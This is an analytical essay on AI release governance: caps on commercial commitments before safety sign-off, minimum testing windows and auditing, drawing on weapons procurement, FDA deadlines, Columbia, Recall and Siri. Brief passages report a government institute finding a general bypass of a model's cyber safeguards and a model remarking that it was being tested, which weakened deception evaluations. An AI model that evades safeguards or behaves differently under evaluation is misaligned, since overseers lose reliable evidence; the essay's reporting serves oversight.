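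OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties review mainly to deployment. Models with "High" capability need adequate safeguards "before they are deployed", while models with "Critical" capability need them during development as well. The second requirement now applies to an actual model, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, designated Astra the first of its models to reach the Critical level, in cybersecurity. The framework has no rule on dates, announcements or contracts. It tells the Safety Advisory Group to make recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That advice is sensible until commitments accumulate, because each one makes a delay more disruptive and gives the group another reason to recommend something milder.

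OpenAI has since moved some of its review earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The stage-by-stage reviews that OpenAI described in November also start well before release. Early review helps because it usually comes before the large commercial commitments. A problem found in training wastes some computing time, but if it isn't found until a week before launch, it could cost $600 million. But the final decision on release still comes last, and nothing in these documents stops the sales team from signing contracts during the earlier reviews. The company's planned rewrite of the Preparedness Framework would be the natural place for a rule on commitments made before sign-off.

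The other large American developers also tie review to releasing or building the model. Google DeepMind requires an accepted safety case before general release and, since a September 2025 revision, before some large internal deployments. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of 2025 prescribes "Do not release" for a high-risk model and "Stop development" for a critical one. xAI's Risk Management Framework, from August 2025, sets "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment", such as answering fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted questions. A company could follow any of these policies and still sign contracts before the first test.

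The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to go ahead with developing a model, offering it on the market or using it only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. The Code also describes a healthy risk culture as one whose incentives discourage excessive risk-taking. A regulator could read this as a warning against bonuses tied to launch dates.

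"Making available" may cover slightly more than deployment. Under the European Commission's general guidance on product law, a product can reach the market through an offer or agreement to transfer it, once manufacture is complete. On that reading, a firm contract for a finished but unreviewed model might itself breach the promise. Nobody seems to have tested this argument, and it would not apply to contracts signed while the model is still in training.

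### Weapons bought before the tests were done

There is little direct evidence on commitment rules at AI companies, but the American armed forces have decades of experience with concurrency, the practice of starting production while development and testing are still under way. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has long criticised it. *Low-Rate Initial Production Used to Buy Weapon Systems Prematurely* (1994) found that the Pentagon had often started production with little or no operational testing, and had bought substantial numbers of weapons that then needed costly changes. The GAO's standing advice is to prove the technology, then the design, then the manufacturing process, and to commit money only as each is proven.

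The Pentagon bought F-35 fighters for years before it finished testing them. The first aircraft flew in December 2006, and the Pentagon began ordering production jets in 2007, with nearly all of the flight testing still ahead. In 2012 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, called the early start of production "acquisition malpractice". Operational testing ended in 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024. By then Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, had delivered nearly 1,000 jets to the United States and its allies. As tests revealed faults, the Pentagon paid to fix aircraft it already owned.

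Under American law, a major weapon can't go beyond low-rate production until operational testing is complete, and if the Pentagon plans to buy more than 10% of the total during low-rate production, it must give Congress its reasons. The United States planned to buy about 2,450 F-35s, so 10% was roughly 245, and its own purchases passed that number years before testing ended. This was legal because exceeding 10% only requires an explanation. An AI company that lets executives exceed its cap by writing a memo should expect them to do so often.

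In a later case, the buyer did refuse. In July 2023 the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s because an upgrade to their computers and software had not passed its tests. Lockheed Martin kept building the jets and parked them. A year later the Pentagon started accepting them again with interim software that was good enough for training, but held back part of the price until the combat-ready version arrived. Withholding acceptance and money gave the government some leverage, but because production continued, each month of refusal added to the number of parked aircraft, and the government settled for less than it had ordered.

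The comparison with weapons buying has limits. A faulty fighter jet has to go back to a hangar for repair, but a developer can change a model on its own servers overnight. That makes early commitment look less dangerous for AI, except when a model's weights are public and nobody can recall them. Weapons tests mostly check whether the product works for the buyer, while a safety review checks whether it will hurt people who never bought it. An AI company also has less incentive to wait, because it can leave outsiders to cover part of the cost of its mistakes, while the government pays for its own.

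The weapons evidence is also disputed. Programmes that start production early may be the urgent or difficult ones, which would overrun anyway, and the Congressional Budget Office found little relationship between concurrency and cost growth when it compared programmes in 1988. Some concurrency is also useful, because early production reveals faults that prototypes don't. The F-35 is good evidence that a commitment made for ordinary reasons can stay in place through 17 years of unfavourable test results, but it doesn't show how often that happens or how much a strict cap would have saved.

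### How an auditor can check

An internal auditor can test a commitment rule with three measures. The number of days from the first commitment to sign-off shows how early the company began making promises. The share of commitment cost incurred before sign-off shows how much of the total the company had already taken on when the veto body decided. The number of launch dates moved at the veto body's request shows whether the company acted on those requests. The auditor has to exclude trivial items from all three measures, because otherwise a minor purchase could count as the first commitment.

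A hypothetical company has a $180 million cap and three launches in a year. The thresholds are based on the same $2 billion harm and 42-day delay as before.

| Launch | Days from first commitment to sign-off | Cost committed by sign-off | Cost committed by launch | Share before sign-off | Requests to move the date | Dates moved | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | $450m | $500m | 90% | 2 | 0 | 43.5% |
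| B | 30 | $60m | $300m | 20% | 1 | 1 | 24% |
| C, from the register | 5 | $10m | $400m | 2.5% | 0 | 0 | 21.5% |
| C, after the audit | 60 | $210m | $400m | 52.5% | 0 | 0 | 31.5% |

Launch A plainly broke the rule, and the refused requests suggest that this mattered. Launch B shows the rule working, because the company made some commitments, stayed well under the cap, and moved the date when the testers needed it to. Launch C also broke the cap, although it looks the best of the three in the register, and its clean entry there was the warning sign. Emails show that, 60 days before sign-off, an executive had promised a partner the model in terms that would have cost $200 million to break. The sales team entered the deal in the register only after the veto body had approved the release. An auditor who only added up the register would have missed the breach, which shows up when each commitment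 in force on launch day is traced back to the first promise.

Anthropic already has part of a process for this. Under its policy, an outside firm reviews roughly once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. That firm could compare the date each major contract was signed with the date of the Responsible Scaling Officer's review. Because the outside review covers procedure and not substance, it could find a late review but could not judge whether a penalty was too large.

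Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public record of changes to the policy, including an October 2024 account of where the company had fallen short. One set of evaluations had finished three days after its three-month deadline. Anthropic said that the extra time had produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The explanation is reasonable, and the admission is more than most companies publish. Still, Anthropic loosened a limit after missing it. An auditor of a commitment rule should record each change to the cap beside the breach that preceded it, so that the board can see whether the company is learning from the rule or weakening it.

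ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what OpenAI's new outside assessors may have access to: model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and researchers. They can learn a lot about whether a model is dangerous. But the list doesn't include sales contracts or the launch calendar, so they might find a serious fault without learning what it would cost the company to act on it.

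Auditors can learn very little from the number of vetoes. Suppose a sound veto body would block 5% of releases, while one that has become afraid to use its veto would block none. The sound body would still have a 60% chance of blocking nothing in ten launches. Someone who began with even odds that the body had become afraid to use its veto should raise that estimate only to about 63% after ten launches without a veto. A body may also have no vetoes because it raises problems early and the developers fix them, which is the best result. A single veto isn't conclusive either, since the body might have used it on a minor model with no customers waiting.

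Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, uses "ethics suppression" to mean oversight that formally exists but has little practical effect on decisions, often because faster development leaves less time for review. The study compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using governance documents, public statements and reports of disputes, which can illustrate the pattern but aren't enough to measure how common it is. To measure that, an auditor needs internal company records, such as requests for more time, conditions attached to approvals and changed dates. These smaller interventions happen more often than vetoes, so they show sooner whether the review body has any influence.

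### Slower launches and quieter promises

One objection to commitment rules is that they keep useful products from people who want them. OpenAI concedes that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases", and a rule on commitments could slow them further. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often the rule changes a decision. In the worked example, a body that saw a 40% chance of averting the harm approved a release it should have blocked, because of commitments already made. That mistake cost $380 million on average. If one launch in ten is like this, preventing the mistake is worth $38 million per launch. At $10 million a day, a ban that delays every launch by ten days costs $100 million per launch, and it would be worthwhile only if it added fewer than four days. A conditional rule that adds one day is clearly worthwhile. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and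 nobody has good data on the real one, but the calculation favours conditions over a ban unless the company can prepare for launches very quickly.

A harder objection to answer is that rules push staff into making informal promises. A salesperson who can't sign a contract may tell a customer that the model is "basically certain for May", which partly commits the company but leaves no record in the register. This is some improvement on a signed contract, because the customer has a weaker legal claim. But breaking the promise does much the same damage to the relationship, and the veto body doesn't know the promise exists. Stricter rules will lead to more of these promises, which is another reason to prefer conditions to a ban.

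Companies can reduce the problem by letting employees register a promise in minutes and by penalizing unregistered promises, including those that turn out well. Employees also need somewhere to ask what they can tell a customer. In 2026, Anthropic expanded its reporting policy to include a route for informal questions about possible violations, and a similar route could help salespeople. After each launch, the auditor can ask a few large customers when they first heard a date and from whom, since customers usually remember and have no reason to protect the sales team.

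Lawyers may object to the register because it records in dollars what the company stood to lose by listening to its safety team. ITPro reported that California is suing OpenAI over what the state's attorney general calls an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A plaintiff in such a case could use a register showing $450 million of commitments on the day of sign-off. But the contracts and emails behind that figure would exist anyway, and a company that kept to its cap would have the best evidence against the accusation.

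## Fixing the time for testing before choosing a date

A cap on commitments keeps a veto affordable, but the veto body also needs evidence to use it. Most of that evidence comes from the review window, the working days between delivery of the release version of the model and the sign-off decision. If executives choose the launch date first, testers get only the time left after training. A company can instead work out how long the tests take and set the date accordingly.

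### Building the window from the tests

Automated tests, in which a program puts thousands of questions to the model, are the quickest. They need a stable version of the model and enough computing time. A few days are usually enough for a first run and for repeating any tests that gave odd results. Agent tests, in which the model works through long tasks using tools such as a web browser, take longer. The testers first have to find the instructions and tools that bring out the model's full ability, because a poor set-up can make a dangerous model look harmless.

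Red-teamers, the experts who try to get past a model's safeguards, need finished safeguards to test. When they succeed, engineers need time to fix the gap, and the red-teamers need time to attack the fix. Outside testers do similar work but take longer to start because they need accounts, paperwork and someone at the company to answer their questions.

Some studies won't fit in any realistic testing window. To learn whether a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work, researchers have to recruit and train people, then compare those who have the model with those who don't, which can take months. The company can run such a study on an earlier version and use the window to check whether the final one is more capable. Before delivery, it can also sign contracts with outside testers and rehearse the tests, as OpenAI's team did with its dry runs for GPT-4o.

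A schedule with invented figures, in working days, might look like this:

| Work | Length | Days of the window |
|---|---|---|
| Give testers access and check that it works | 2 | 1–2 |
| Automated tests | 4 | 3–6 |
| Agent tests | 10 | 3–12 |
| Red-teaming of the safeguards | 8 | 3–10 |
| Repairs | 3 | 11–13 |
| Red-teaming of the repairs | 4 | 14–17 |
| Outside testing | 15 | 3–17 |
| Analysis and report | 5 | 18–22 |
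| Veto body reads, asks questions and decides | 3 | 23–25 |
| Slack, for use at any stage | 5 | 26–30 |

The tasks would take 54 days if done one after another. Because many of them overlap, they can all be finished in 25 days, the length of the longest chain. Five days of slack bring the window to 30 working days, or six weeks. Hiring more people for the automated tests wouldn't shorten the window. Outside testing and the sequence of attack, repair and renewed attack both end on day 17, so the company would have to speed up both to save even one day. If the company also needs five working days after sign-off to prepare the launch, the earliest date it can choose is 35 working days after delivery.

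### Starting and restarting the clock

The testing period should start when the testers confirm that they have working access to the version customers will get, with its safeguards, tools and standing instructions. Developers will want to count from the end of training, but testers can't do much with a model that has no safeguards yet or that limits them to a hundred questions. The testers should record the start date themselves.

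Any further training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and should restart the whole testing window. Even a small round of training can alter how readily a model refuses a request, and nobody can tell from the amount of training which other behaviours have changed. A new safeguard restarts only the red-teaming, and a new tool mainly restarts the agent tests. If engineers compress the model to make it cheaper to run, a few days of comparison tests can show whether a full restart is necessary. A change of price or name doesn't require any retesting. The testers should decide which rule applies, because developers trying to meet a launch date have a reason to avoid a restart.

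Restarts cause long delays, partly by design. A team that knows a late adjustment will delay it by 30 days will save the adjustment for the next model or make it before delivery. But the team might also put off a safety repair, so the schedule has to include time for repairs from the beginning, as the one above does.

### What a two-week slip removes

If training finishes two weeks late and the launch date doesn't move, the window shrinks from 30 working days to 20. Access, analysis and the veto body's decision still take ten days, which leaves testers ten days, although their longest chain of work needs 15. The five days of slack in the schedule absorbed half of the delay, and without them the testers would have had only five days.

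The agent tests just fit into ten days, but outside testers lose a third of their time. The red-teamers finish their first attack on day 10 of the shorter window, which leaves the engineers only two of the three days they need for repairs and leaves nobody time to attack the repaired safeguards. The company would then launch with its least-tested safeguards in the places where testers had found a weakness.

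The veto body could ask for the two weeks back. On the figures used earlier, a 14-day delay costs $140 million in lost profit. If the possible harm is $2 billion and there are no commitments, the body should ask whenever it sees more than a 7% chance that the extra time would avert the harm. If $600 million of commitments fall due on the missed date, the threshold rises to 37%, and the testers would need fairly strong evidence of danger to get time to look for it.

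Each working day of late delivery should move the earliest sign-off one working day later, so that delays don't shorten testing. To protect its launch date, the company has to allow for late training before the testing window opens. Past delays are the best guide to how much time to allow. Suppose the last ten models reached the testers 0, 0, 3, 4, 5, 5, 8, 10, 12 and 25 working days late. The average is about seven days, but an allowance of seven days would have covered only six of the ten models, while twelve would have covered nine.

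That allowance does little harm while the date is private, because a model that arrives on time can launch early. The slack inside the window is a separate reserve for broken tests and surprising results. If product managers can use it to make up for late training, the testers will have none left when a test fails.

### How long testers have had

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter and described testing as less thorough, with fewer resources. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, evaluators sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023.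 All three articles relay the same newspaper's reporting, so they don't independently confirm it.

The comparison with GPT-4 is also imperfect. OpenAI said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer, so that period included changing the model as well as testing it. Automation has since made some tests much faster, and OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had become more efficient. But automation helps less with dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for, and one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the work.

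The newspaper also raised the problem of testing one version and releasing another. OpenAI replied that the earlier versions were essentially the same as the released ones. That may well be true, but only comparison tests on the final version can confirm it.

Some outside testers have published how long they had with a model before its launch. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models can act on their own, got an earlier version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 about a week before the launch in February 2025. It had about three weeks with o3, which OpenAI released that April, and described even this as relatively short. METR had tried o3 only with simple tools and expected that more work would bring out better performance, so its score probably understated the risk.

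Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or scheme against their users, received an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo found no serious misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but this was weak evidence because the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo expected better experiments to take significant time, so it declined to give a formal assessment.

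| Model | Tester | Time | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | OpenAI's evaluators | Six months | One tester: some dangers emerged only after two months |
| OpenAI models, early 2025 | Staff and outside groups | Days, sometimes under a week | One tester: "reckless" |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | About 7 days | Tested an earlier version |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | About 21 days | Short time, simple tools, higher scores likely |
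| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days from first access to launch | Too little evidence for a formal assessment |

A 12-day period that starts on a Saturday includes only eight full working days before the launch. An outside tester in the invented schedule has 15 working days, and it isn't clear that even 15 would have been enough for Apollo, which had to design new experiments and run them. A veto body that receives a "no assessment" should treat it as missing evidence, because readers can easily mistake it for good news when the report also notes that the tester found nothing alarming.

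In April 2026, experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, took six hours to find a general method of getting past the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final set-up because the version it received had a configuration fault. A few days of slack in the schedule, and a rule that the testing period starts only once testers have working access, are meant to allow for this kind of fault.

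Six hours was enough to find a weakness but would have been far too little to show that none existed. A short test can therefore justify a veto, but not much confidence in a release. The number of days also doesn't reflect how many people worked on the tests or what they could see. A tester with one account and no view of the model's reasoning may learn less in a month than an insider does in a week.

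Embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, could save the days that others spend waiting for accounts. Anthropic has begun working with them, its chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the second of two essays on slowing AI development. According to *Anthropic pone un límite al uso de IA*, METR used Anthropic's internal data in a 5 November report to estimate that scores for the company's models on a set of tests had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If new models also arrive more often, a 30-day window will take up more of the time between them, and executives will be more tempted to shorten it.

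### Drugs approved just before a deadline

AI companies haven't published enough data to show whether short windows lead to worse decisions, but drug regulators have, because their mistakes later appear as safety warnings and withdrawals. Under a 1992 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects fees from drug companies and promises quick decisions in return. Its 2008 target was to decide on 90% of new applications within ten months, and the fees paid for about half of its $680 million review budget, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

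In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the New England Journal of Medicine of drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its deadlines. They counted a drug as having a severe problem if it left the market for safety reasons or later needed a black box warning, the strongest on an American label. By their first count, 14% of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline had such a problem, compared with 3% of the others.

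The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings but said that the agency's own records had missed many too. His corrected figures, as KFF Health News reported them, were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. This made the risk near a deadline three times as high, rather than nearly five times.

Those percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a handful of corrections changed the ratio substantially. A standard 95% confidence interval for the ten-point gap runs from about 2 to 18 points. The corrected figures still suggest a difference, but they are a weak basis for estimating its size.

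A late approval could also be a sign of a risky drug rather than a hurried decision, because reviewers may spend longest on the drugs they have doubts about. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) compared approvals just before the deadline with those in the periods on either side and at the same point in reviews before the deadlines existed. Approvals bunched up just before the deadline, as they should if the deadline matters, and those approvals were associated with more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts.

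The bunching is good evidence that deadlines affected when decisions were made. It is harder to establish whether they made the decisions worse, because the drugs that reviewers hurried through may still have differed from the rest. *Time Enough for Safety*, a reply by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, argued that the 2012 study left out obvious alternative explanations and contained clear errors. With cleaned data and more variables, they found no robust or statistically significant link between time pressure and later safety problems. Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had also written to the journal about the 2008 study, was defending his own agency. But the errors in the earlier dataset were real, and the critics' result deserves as much weight as Carpenter's. With so few bad outcomes, a study can easily miss a real effect or find a false one.

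Carpenter and colleagues also suggested, based on records of the FDA's advisory committees, that the damage might happen in the last stages of a review, when officials should be settling the warnings on the label and the plan for managing risks. The two-week slip in the invented schedule had a similar effect. It removed the repairs and the retest but left the first round of tests almost intact.

Their account of the regulator's incentives fits too. A missed deadline is obvious to everyone and may soon lose the agency money, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. But they acknowledged that the deadlines could do more good than harm if patients got useful drugs sooner.

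The FDA's review clock starts when a company submits its application, so a company that files two weeks late gets its answer two weeks late and the reviewers keep their full time. If the company makes a major change to its application during the review, the agency can extend the deadline by three months. If rushed decisions are a problem even at the FDA, they should be worse at an AI developer whose launch date stays fixed when the model arrives late for testing.

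### The December surge

Deadlines can also be informal. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that 18.64% of drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, compared with about 8.5% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before each country's important holidays. Drugs approved during these surges were associated with more hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths than other drugs, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020).

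Cohen and colleagues attribute the pattern to "desk-clearing", in which regulators hurry to finish work before a natural break in the calendar. The link with side effects was strongest for the drugs that regulators had rushed the most. The holiday timing makes this explanation more convincing, because there is no obvious reason for risky drugs to become ready just before different holidays in different countries. Companies might still time their applications so that weaker drugs arrive in busy periods, and the study can't rule that out because it wasn't an experiment. It separates the effect of the calendar from the difficulty of the drug better than the FDA studies do, but it doesn't show how many days an AI developer should allow for a review.

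Cohen and colleagues propose two remedies that carry over fairly well to AI. The first is to spread approvals more evenly over the year. An AI company could refuse to schedule two sign-offs in the same fortnight if the same people have to test both models. The second is a "holding tank", in which regulators look again at some drugs from busy periods before giving the final go-ahead. A developer could likewise release a model to a small group of users after a December sign-off and require a second decision in January before a general launch. This works only if the company hasn't already promised everyone access in December.

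### NASA's date in February 2004

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its report that August and blamed NASA's organization as well as the foam. Part of the report covered a launch date that was still a year away when the accident happened.

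NASA had committed to launching Node 2, a module that would complete the American core of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. After years of overspending on the station, NASA's leaders treated the date as a test of whether the agency could keep its word. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to it. The board found that the schedule required four flights in the five months before the deadline and left no margin for unforeseen problems.

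Foam had already hit part of another shuttle during its launch in October 2002. Managers asked for an analysis but let further flights go ahead before it was finished. When foam struck Columbia in January, some of them worried about its effect on the schedule for later flights. The board said only that the countdown "may have begun to influence" managers' decisions, including those about the October strike.

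The investigators could read emails and question the people involved, so they could trace how a date affected particular decisions, which the drug studies can't do. But they studied one disaster and knew how it had ended. NASA had accepted foam damage for years before anyone set the 2004 date, and it might have flown Columbia anyway. The case shows how schedule pressure can affect people who never decided to trade safety for punctuality, but it can't show how often that pressure leads to disaster. It also shows that a later flight's deadline affected decisions about Columbia's flight. An AI company that checks only the launch at hand could miss pressure from the next one.

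### What the law requires

The main laws and codes on advanced AI set deadlines for reports, but a developer can meet those deadlines however short its testing was. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer should give its safety report to the European Commission's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. If it is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report, it can send the full version up to 15 working days later. The Code also rightly expects evaluators to have adequate time, but it doesn't set a minimum length for every review.

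California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The largest developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and say how much outsiders were involved. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its best-known time limit is 72 hours for reporting a safety incident, by which point the chance to test before release has passed.

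None of the three sets a minimum review window. A developer could test a model for two days, disclose that in its report and launch the next day. The publicity might discourage this, and such a short test could count against the developer under the Code's requirement of adequate time. But a veto body that wants 30 days can't point to a law that guarantees them. A fixed legal minimum would also have a drawback, since 30 days might be too long for a small update and far too short for a model with new abilities.

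### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that after it finishes training a model more capable than its predecessors, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems in a loop that people can't follow. According to *Anthropic pone un límite al uso de IA*, the company can use the model for safety and alignment work during the wait, once it considers internal use safe. The measure is voluntary and experimental.

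The wait has some features of a good review window. Its length is set in advance, and it starts at an event in training, so it moves if training slips. Waiting longer also triggers no contract penalties, because Anthropic hasn't promised customers that it will use a new model for its own research by a certain date. But waiting does slow Anthropic relative to its rivals, possibly by a lot.

But the wait doesn't apply to public releases, and it requires no sign-off at the end. Fourteen calendar days include ten working days, which is about enough for the agent tests in the invented schedule but too few for the outside testing. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* noted that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. He wants a law to require that longer wait for models that are a significant leap, with narrow exceptions for safety work and an authority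 that can extend the wait. Reuters saw the difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies from investors and rivals. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

Scripps News reported that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed training its next one by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delays costly. Unlike the 14-day wait, the pause affects releases, but it has no published length, so it doesn't guarantee testers a minimum amount of time next time.

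Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticizes the wait because nobody outside Anthropic can see whether the company observes it, and because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. The second criticism is more serious. An embedded evaluator could check the wait by comparing the day training ended with the first day researchers used the model, but those dates can't settle whether an experiment counts as safety work if it made the model both safer and more capable.

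A minimum review window for public releases would be easier to check, because a public release is easy to identify. The company would publish three dates for each model: when testers confirmed working access to the final version, when the veto body signed off, and when customers got the model. Testers could dispute the first date.

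## Announcing a launch without promising it

A company that bases its launch date on how long its tests take still has to decide when to announce the launch. Most launches become public in steps, and the early steps are easy to undo.

### From a hint to a date

A launch announcement usually starts with a hint from an executive, such as a post promising "something big next month". The company can withdraw a hint this vague with almost no consequences, because nobody can say what it failed to deliver. A hint that names a feature and a month is already a launch date, and an executive can post one in seconds without the testers or the finance department seeing it.

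Event invitations usually follow. If the invitation doesn't name the model, the company can show something else when the veto body blocks the release. If the invitation names the model, the company has to cancel and pay for the venue, or face an audience that came for a different product. A staff party like the one for GPT-4o is even cheaper to cancel.

Companies often brief journalists before a launch under embargo, which means the journalists agree not to publish before a set time. The company can change the time by email, but it can't take back what it told them, and the embargo may not stop them from reporting that the launch was postponed. Reporters need only a few days to write their articles, so a company loses little by briefing them after sign-off.

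Paid advertising costs more to reverse. The company can cancel future advertisements and perhaps recover some of the money, but people may already have bought something because of the advertisements they saw, and those customers can sue.

Announcing a date is the hardest step to reverse because others plan around it. Manufacturers schedule production, shops clear shelves, and investors adjust their forecasts. A delay then creates the risk to the share price that the studies of product delays measured. The company can name a new date, but people have less reason to believe it.

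### Recall and the June ship date

Microsoft took several of these steps at once. On 20 May 2024 it presented Copilot+ PCs, a new class of Windows computers. Their most striking feature was Recall, which regularly saves images of the screen so that users can search for anything they have seen. In *Introducing Copilot+ PCs* (2024), Microsoft promised a preview of Recall from 18 June, when the computers would go on sale. Acer, ASUS, Dell, HP, Lenovo and Samsung were making them, and customers could order immediately. According to Axios' *Microsoft unveils Copilot+, a new brand for AI PCs* (2024), Microsoft hoped to start a new cycle of PC buying and pledged that more than 50 million AI PCs would ship within a year.

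A searchable record of everything on a screen is also useful to a thief. After criticism, Microsoft announced changes on 7 June in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on, and users would have to prove they were present before searching it. The images would stay encrypted until they did, and Microsoft also encrypted the search index. It was adding these basic protections 11 days before launch, yet it repeated the launch date of 18 June. On 13 June it withdrew Recall from the launch and said volunteers in its Windows Insider testing programme would get it first, "in the coming weeks".

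Microsoft (2024) later moved that test to October, and Windows Report's *Microsoft finally launches the controversial Recall feature after a long delay* says it began in November. Microsoft's *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025) announced general availability from 25 April 2025, ten months after the original date. Windows Central reported that users in the European Economic Area had to wait longer.

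The computers went on sale on time, although CRN Australia's *Microsoft Delays Controversial Recall Feature, Undercutting Copilot+ PC Launch* treated the loss of Recall as a blow to them. Microsoft could block the feature and keep the date because it could add Recall later through a software update. If the computers had needed Recall to work, the same decision would have stopped sales at six other companies. The case shows that a company can withdraw a dated feature at five days' notice, but Microsoft didn't disclose in these posts who made the decision, so the case isn't evidence that a veto body could have forced the withdrawal.

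### The Siri features Apple advertised

At its developer conference in June 2024, Apple previewed a version of Siri that could use a person's messages and emails, understand what was on the screen and control apps more precisely. Apple promoted these features on its website and in a television commercial starring Bella Ramsey, according to MacRumors' *Siri Settlement Approved* (2026). The iPhone 16 went on sale that September while the campaign was running. On 7 March 2025, Apple postponed the features to some time in "the coming year", according to MacTech's *Apple’s class action lawsuit over the delayed ‘more personalized’ Siri* (2026). It then pulled advertisements that had run for several months, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026).

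Customers sued within two weeks, alleging false advertising and unfair competition (Axios, *Apple sued for false advertising over Apple Intelligence*, 2025). Fortune (2026) reported in May that Apple had agreed to pay $250 million, and a judge gave preliminary approval on 17 July. The settlement covers roughly 36 million American owners, according to The Next Web. Each eligible device earns $25, or up to $95 if few people claim. GadgetBond's *Apple Siri AI settlement could pay $61 per iPhone* (2026) put the likely payment at $61 or more. Claims close on 21 December 2026 (Levine, *Apple Intelligence Settlement*, 2026). Apple planned to release the new Siri in September 2026, more than two years after the preview.

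Apple settled for $250 million, only about five hours of its sales, without a ruling that it broke the law. The settlement covers phones bought from 10 June 2024, the day of the preview, to 29 March 2025, three weeks after the postponement. Every eligible phone Apple sold in those nine months added a possible claim, so postponing the features in November would probably have cost less than postponing them in March, even if Apple had made no new promises in between. A company that doubts it can deliver an advertised feature on time should pull the advertisements straight away, while it is still deciding whether to delay.

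A similar bill could determine whether a smaller developer can afford to veto a release. In the worked example, the bill would raise the threshold for blocking a release by 12.5 percentage points.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would let verified adults generate erotica. He hadn't told his staff first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* gives the promised date as the first quarter of 2026. The feature would produce text but no explicit images, audio or video, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

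OpenAI had recently set up a council of outside experts on well-being, whose members it lists as including psychologists and a physician. In January the council unanimously opposed the plan, and one member warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder also reported that the company's age check classified about 12% of minors as adults. Around 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so up to 12 million of them could have gained access.

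OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company wanted to first research the effects of sexual conversations and emotional attachment. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) adds that staff had objected and that investors saw too little profit to justify the risk. Thubron puts more weight on OpenAI's shift to business products. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

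OpenAI confirmed the indefinite hold, but the accounts of the council's opposition and the age check's error rate come from the Wall Street Journal. The council could only advise, and the feature was unusually easy to abandon because no manufacturer had built a device around it and the expected profit was small. An equally unanimous objection to a model worth billions might have achieved much less.

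### Safety reasons and quality reasons

Recall put users' private information at risk, whereas the new Siri apparently just didn't work well enough. Nover's *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises* cites a Bloomberg report that the technology was a "barely working prototype" when Apple began promoting it in the autumn of 2024.

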